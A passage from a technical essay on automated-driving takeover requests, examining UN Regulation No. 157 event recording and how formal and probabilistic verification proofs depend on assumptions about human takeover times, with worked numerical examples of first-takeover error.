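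The back-up does not affect the second term of the formula, because taking over switches the system off. In the British trials, people with phones often began driving while still using them, which shortened their takeover times. The regulation is meant to prevent such takeovers. A driver who merely takes hold of the wheel during a request regains control only if the car confirms that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned towards the driving task. But a driver who brakes while holding the wheel can switch the system off without that check. If 86.1% of drivers take over and one in 1,000 of them then causes harm, the second term is 8.6 in 10,000, six times the first.

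This defence helps partial automation much less, because the driver may have only a second or two to act in a fault such as the sideways pull. The 20-driver test is therefore weakest for partially automated systems, whose approval depends on it most.

### What monitoring in service can add

Unlike laboratories, cars on the road can supply hundreds of first takeover requests to people who bought the car for themselves. Under UN Regulation No. 157, each car must record every takeover request with its reason, every deactivation with the control that caused it, and every automatic stop. The record of an automatic stop after an unanswered request is direct evidence that the driver did not respond.

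However, the recorder has limits for this purpose. The United Nations text requires it to store an event type, a reason, a date, a time and the software version, but nothing that identifies the driver or counts that driver's earlier requests. It records times in whole seconds, which is too coarse to show a one-second delay in a single takeover, although an average over thousands would reveal it. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote treats a capacity of 2,500 entries as equivalent to about six months of use, so the record of an owner's first request could disappear within the first year unless the manufacturer collected it separately.

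How quickly monitoring can help depends on the event. Owners meet planned requests at motorway exits within days, so a fleet of a few hundred cars could soon supply the 299 first exposures needed for a 1% bound. If a driver gets an urgent request for an unexpected obstacle only once in ten years, 299 such requests take about 3,000 driver-years, and a few of them will be repeat exposures. Ten thousand drivers would accumulate that many driver-years in under four months, but the first of them to meet the event would do so under an approval based on other people's practised responses.

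An authority could reduce that exposure by approving a low speed first and a higher one after enough drivers' first takeover requests had gone well. No. 157 first set a limit of 60 km/h and raised it to 130 km/h within two years, but kept the same ten-second minimum. A staged approval based on first requests would also need records that link each request to a driver, which No. 157 does not require.

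## Formal proofs that assume a human takeover

An approval test with 20 drivers does not establish how the next driver will respond. Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every situation in a model. If the system relies on a person, the proof must include an assumption about that person. In the published examples, this assumption comes from reaction-time research, simulator data or estimates still to be made.

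### What a proof covers

Formal verification starts with a model, a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings. An engineer states a property, such as "the car never hits the lorry", and a mathematician or a computer program then proves that it holds in every course of events the model allows.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a stopped lorry, which is then 194 metres away. In the model, the driver's braking slows the car at 6 m/s², so the car needs 64 metres to stop. That leaves 130 metres, which the car covers in 4.7 seconds. The theorem is that if the driver brakes within 4.6 seconds, the car stops short of the lorry.

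The proof covers every response time from zero to 4.6 seconds, whereas an experiment could sample only a few of them. It doesn't cover a driver who needs five seconds or who never brakes, because the model contains no such driver. Verification tools often use the same form, in which assumptions about the surroundings imply guarantees about the system. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the driver sleeps through the request, the assumption is false, so the formula is true and the tool reports no error.

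In their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed giving AI systems guarantees of this kind, using a world model, a safety specification (the property) and a verifier that produces a proof others can audit. The world model should include every future effect that matters for the specification, so it must often include people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours, without necessarily giving each one a probability, and proving the property for every behaviour in the set. In the lorry example, the set is "brakes at any moment up to 4.6 seconds", and choosing it amounts to making the takeover assumption.

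### Warning the driver *T* steps ahead

Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, wanted a controller that drives by itself and calls on a human only when necessary. They used synthesis, in which a program constructs the controller from the specification so that it is correct by design. Sometimes no fully automatic controller can meet the specification, because other road users could always force a failure. In that case their algorithm adds a human:

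1. It works out a counterstrategy, the moves by which other road users could force a violation.
2. It marks the states from which failure is unavoidable and excludes every state fewer than *T* steps away from them. *T* is a whole number that stands for the human's response time.
3. Among the remaining moves, it finds the cheapest set that cuts off every route to failure. The cost reflects how likely a failure is and how long the human would have to drive.
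4. The automatic controller drives on the assumption that nobody makes those moves. A monitor alerts the human as soon as somebody does.

Li and colleagues proved that the alert comes at least *T* steps before any unsafe state, and that the automatic controller stays correct for *T* − 1 steps after the alert. They assume that the human takes over during or after those steps.

In their worked example, car A must keep car B in view on a road divided into ten squares, while car C may cut in between them. With *T* = 1, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by B and C, all from the cars' opening positions, that should trigger an alert. The opening position therefore seems to be one move away from a state in which C can force a failure. The theorem requires every such state to be at least *T* steps from the start, so even *T* = 2 would apparently put this example outside its scope. A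 longer response time would need a longer road or better sensors.

The algorithm takes *T* as an input, and Li and colleagues note that *T* can differ between drivers. The only figure they give in seconds is a reaction time of 1 to 2.5 seconds, cited from a 1982 report on how drivers react to events on the road. That report predates automated driving, so it can't describe people who return to driving after using a phone or watching a film. Li and colleagues don't say how many seconds the single step in their example lasts.

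The theorem's guarantee also ends at the handover. Li and colleagues let the human respond to the road in any way, because the designer can't control the human. This avoids unrealistic assumptions about driving skill. The guarantee doesn't cover silent failures either, because the monitor can raise an alert only about moves that the sensors detect. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), which discusses the method among other ways of dealing with impossible specifications, notes that falling back on a human may be an option only in specific settings.

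### Drivers as probabilities

Unlike a fixed *T*, probabilistic verification can distinguish a driver who is half a second late from one who never acts. It commonly uses a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. A typical property to verify is that the probability of leaving the road stays below 1%.

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, built such a chain from simulator recordings. They collected over an hour of data from several people on four courses, while a phone app prompted the drivers to take calls or send texts and a motion-sensing camera recorded their arms. They sorted the recordings into 150 typical situations according to the road ahead and the driver's posture. For each situation, they collected the steering over the next 1.2 seconds and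 calculated the paths the car would take. If 10% of the paths ran off the road, the model moved from that situation to an unsafe state with a probability of 10%.

Since these percentages are estimates, Sadigh and colleagues let each one vary within a range and calculated the worst case. They compared three versions of the model on a winding stretch of road:

- With single values, the model gave a much lower probability of leaving the road, which they considered potentially too optimistic.
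- With a simple interval around each value, the probability rose so much that they thought the result might be overcautious.
- With a likelihood range, which contains the probabilities that fit the recorded data reasonably well, the result lay in between. They used this version for the rest of their analysis.

The intervals were narrower than their label suggests. The rule gives a range from *c* × *p* to (2 − *c*) × *p*, where *p* is the observed share and *c* is the modeller's confidence in the data. With *c* at 95%, an observed 10% becomes a range of 9.5% to 10.5%, regardless of the number of recordings. If the 10% came from 2 paths out of 20, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 30%.

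The rule is especially unsafe for events that never occurred in the data, because a *p* of zero gives a range from zero to zero. If all 20 drivers in a test responded, a modeller using the rule would set the probability of no response to exactly zero in the proof, but the confidence bound from the same test is 13.9%. The likelihood range does not have this flaw, since it allows a small probability for unobserved outcomes.

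However, both kinds of range describe only the variation within the recordings, not differences between simulator and road or between people who expect trouble and people who don't. The participants also steered by hand throughout, so the model describes distracted driving and doesn't include a takeover.

### Keeping the driver ready

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) applies probabilistic verification to automated lane keeping, the function that UN Regulation No. 157 covers. When the driver's attention drops, the controller switches on alerts or slows the car so that the driver can respond if a takeover request comes later.

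The example has three levels of attention, two alerts and two speeds. The controller must choose one of eight combinations of alerts and speed in each of 16 situations, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible controllers. A search program looked for the best compromises between risk, annoyance to the driver and progress over a four-hour journey. For each candidate, a model checker calculated all three values. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer.

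The numbers that describe the driver are much harder to obtain than those that describe the controller. An engineer can measure how long the controller takes to act, but Calinescu and colleagues write that the rates at which drivers lose and regain attention "must be estimated". They suggest estimating them from published studies, manufacturers' experiments and data from cars in use, but they found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive.

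Calinescu, Imrie, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, developed the approach for controllers that rely on neural networks. They tried it in simulation on a robot that had to avoid collisions and on a system for keeping drivers attentive. According to the University of York's project page, *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, a neural network in the driver system predicts the driver's response time from body sensors and car data, and ordinary software issues alerts if the driver seems too distracted. The takeover assumption then depends partly on a prediction about the current driver.

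In the kind of Markov chain used in the 2021 design, the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution, which depends only on its mean. If a modeller described takeover times this way with a mean of 2.7 seconds, 7.5% of drivers would need more than seven seconds, compared with 0.5% under a log-normal distribution with the same mean and a moderate spread. The chain also has no memory, so a driver who has never received a takeover request behaves exactly like one who has received fifty, unless the modeller adds separate states for the two.

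### A valid proof with the wrong driver

Suppose that a car stops steering seven seconds after a takeover request, and that the property is that a human has control by then. To calculate the probability of failure, the engineers assume log-normal takeover times with a median *m* of 2.5 seconds and a log-SD (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.4. This gives a mean of 2.7 seconds, the average that Zhang and colleagues found. The share of drivers who act too late is

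P(*T* > 7) = 1 − Φ((ln 7 − ln *m*) / 0.4)

where *T* is now the takeover time in seconds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term in brackets is 2.57, so 0.5% of drivers are too late. But this curve describes practised participants, and first takeovers take about one second longer. With a median of 3.5 seconds, the term falls to 1.73 and the share rises to 4.2%. If 2% of drivers never respond, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.042, or 6.1%.

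Assume further that the car issues one critical takeover request per 10,000 hours of automated driving:

| Drivers in the model | Too late or never | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Later takeovers, median 2.5 s | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| First takeovers, median 3.5 s | 4.2% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| First takeovers, and 2% never respond | 6.1% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the engineers use the top row but the owners match the bottom row, the proof is still valid, but the failure rate it gives for the real car is too low by a factor of about 12. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 250 hours a year, the engineers would expect about 13 failures a year and the owners would have about 150.

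The figures for first takeovers are the right ones because critical requests are so rare. An owner with 250 hours a year would meet an average of 0.25 critical requests in ten years, so 88% of all critical requests in the fleet would be a driver's first.

The size of the error depends on how the extra second is distributed among drivers. If every driver were exactly one second slower, only 1.4% would miss the limit. The 4.2% figure is based on the assumption that slow drivers lose more time than fast ones. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times correlated at 0.82 across 397 experimental conditions, so the spread tends to grow with the mean, as in a log-normal curve with a fixed log-SD.

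The result also depends on the deadline, which is 4.7 seconds rather than seven for a driver who has to brake for the lorry. By then, 6% of practised drivers and 23% of first-time drivers would not have acted, excluding those who never respond. The gap between the two groups narrows to a factor of four, but both figures are far too high for a safety argument. Choosing different participants cannot correct the mistake of treating the whole time budget as the driver's deadline.

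### Ranges and worst cases

One repair is to replace each single value with a range and claim only what holds at the worst end. Suppose the median lies between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the log-SD between 0.3 and 0.5, and the share of drivers who never respond between 0% and 5%. The probability of failure then lies between 0.03% and 17.5% per critical request. The upper figure is equivalent to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, about 35 times the engineers' original figure.

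Such a claim is more honest but much weaker, and a regulator may reject it. The manufacturer then has to pay for better data, warn drivers earlier or lower the car's speed. In the method of Li and colleagues, a larger *T* makes the controller request a takeover earlier, often in situations that would have resolved without one.

The worst-case sets that Dalrymple and colleagues propose need no probabilities. But if the set includes a driver who never responds, a car that relies on a takeover cannot be proved safe. The designer has to add something that works without the driver, such as an automatic stop, and then needs premises about how safe the stop is. In their 2021 design, Calinescu and colleagues consider their predictions of driver behaviour accurate enough because the lane-keeping system can stop the car whenever necessary. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With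 Human Operators* (2015) takes an intermediate approach, with control protocols that account for operators' uncertainties and imperfections.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for carrying doubt about a model into the final claim. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

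(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a proof assumes that every driver acts within seven seconds, and counts each critical request as a step. If the assumption fails for 0.5% of requests, the probability that ten requests in a row end safely is 95%. If it fails for 6.1%, the probability is 53%. The formula needs a value for this failure rate, ε, and estimating it from practised participants would again ignore the first-failure effect.

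### Parameters for the first takeover and for the simulator

A model can treat first takeovers separately by including a variable that records whether the driver has already had a request of this kind. It then assigns a slower response and a higher rate of non-response to drivers who have not. In the lane-keeping example, this would double the number of states from 48 to 96. If the controller could also treat new users differently, it would have 32 choices to make instead of 16. The number of possible controllers would rise from about 10¹⁴ to about 10²⁹, making a good one harder to find.

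The larger burden is collecting data, since bounding the non-response rate at 1% takes 299 first exposures without a failure. If the car can't recognise a borrower or a new owner, the safe default is to treat every driver as new, which gives experienced users more warnings.

Another parameter can represent the move from simulator to road:

ln(road time) = ln(simulator time) + *b*

The bias term *b* is positive if drivers are slower on the road than in the simulator and negative if they are faster. Its sign is uncertain because simulator drivers expect a takeover, which makes their times too short, but face no danger, which makes their times too long. An engineer might therefore give *b* a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so that the road median has a two-in-three chance of lying between 26% below and 35% above the simulator median.

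Even a bias that is zero on average raises the probability of failure, because a longer road median adds more late drivers than an equally likely shorter one removes. The two sources of spread combine to a log-SD of 0.5, since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². With the first-takeover median of 3.5 seconds, the share of drivers who take over too late rises from 4.2% to 8.3%. Including the 2% who never respond brings the total to 10.1%.

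The 8.3% is an average over the engineer's uncertainty about the bias. Every car in the fleet has the same bias, so the true share might be 1% or 20%, and adding cars does not average out the error. The term is useful mainly because the engineer has to choose a figure for an error that is otherwise set to zero in a proof. To justify that figure, researchers would need to directly compare unsuspecting drivers in the simulator and in the car.

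### Checking the premise while the car drives

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that people or software be able to check a world model against events while the system runs. Li and colleagues' monitor does this for other road users by alerting the driver as soon as one of them breaks an assumption. The assumption about the driver is harder to check, because by the time seven seconds have passed without a response, the car has already reached its limit.

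A useful check has to predict the failure. *DeepTake* (2020) describes the neural network that Calinescu and colleagues planned to use for this. It uses data from the car, wearable sensors and a pre-drive questionnaire to predict whether a driver will take over, how quickly and how well, with accuracies of 96%, 93% and 83%. When the network's predictions cannot be shown to be robust, the 2021 design lowers its estimate of the driver's attention as a precaution.

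Accuracy is a poor measure for rare failures. If 2% of drivers never respond, a program that always predicts a response is 98% accurate but detects none of them. A better evaluation counts how many non-responders the predictor catches and how many other drivers it wrongly flags. Suppose it catches 90% of non-responders and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 drivers, 20 would not respond, and it would flag 18 of them along with 49 who would have responded. If the car then slows down or stops for everyone it flags, undetected non-responders would fall from 2% of drivers to 0.2%, but nearly three in four interventions would be unnecessary. The car also makes these checks throughout the journey.

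The predictor also becomes a premise of the proof. If researchers train it on forewarned participants, it models readiness in people who are waiting for a request. Drivers on the Swedish test track looked at the balloon car and still hit it, so even a perfect measure of visual attention would have missed some of them. A check on the driver can reduce the error in a takeover assumption, but engineers have to verify the check on first responses too.

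### Updating from service data

Engineers can revise their first estimate as they collect data on real takeovers. One way is to treat the original estimate as if it came from observed requests. For example, they could count a first-request failure rate of 6% as 6 failures in 100 requests. If 500 first critical requests in service then produce 20 failures, the new estimate is 26 out of 600, or 4.3%. The engineers rerun the verification with the new value and restrict the system if the result no longer meets the target.

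At one critical request per 10,000 hours, collecting 500 of them takes five million hours of automated driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars accumulates that in about ten weeks, but a fleet of 5,000 takes four years. Until then, the owners drive under the old estimate. The engineers also have to exclude routine requests, which would pull the estimate down.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest updating the model for each driver and building a new controller when that driver's behaviour changes significantly. This suits everyday attention, which a car can observe for hours every week. But it can't predict how the driver will respond to a first critical request, because the car has no such response to learn from until that request happens.

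Old data can also stop applying. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles safely before human drivers get used to automated vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them. Owners' behavior could also change as they grow more confident in the car. A software update may change how the system behaves or what its requests sound like, and the manufacturer then has to decide how much of the earlier record still applies.

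### Whether stating the assumption helps

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that the world is too complex to model accurately, and how people respond during a takeover looks like a good example. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every way of making a system safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit and can include uncertainty about them.

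The reply is persuasive in the case of takeover. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, anyone can find *T*, ask where its value came from and rerun the algorithm with another. The assumption is much harder to find in a seven-second time budget that engineers derived from an average and then built into a warning system. A formal model also lets a reviewer calculate, before anyone builds a car, how much the result depends on the human, as with the factor of 12.

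But an assumption can be explicit and still go unexamined for decades, as happened with the three-second reaction time used in the Boeing 737 MAX assessment. A proof may even make readers less likely to question such a figure, if they mistake the proof's rigour for evidence about the driver.

The explicit part is also often incomplete. A premise such as "the driver acts within seven seconds with a probability of 99.5%" gives a time and a probability but doesn't specify the driver, the event or the experiment behind the figure. Adding these details takes almost no effort. With them, a reviewer of the worked example would have seen that the 0.5% came from practised participants, which accounts for most of the twelvefold error.
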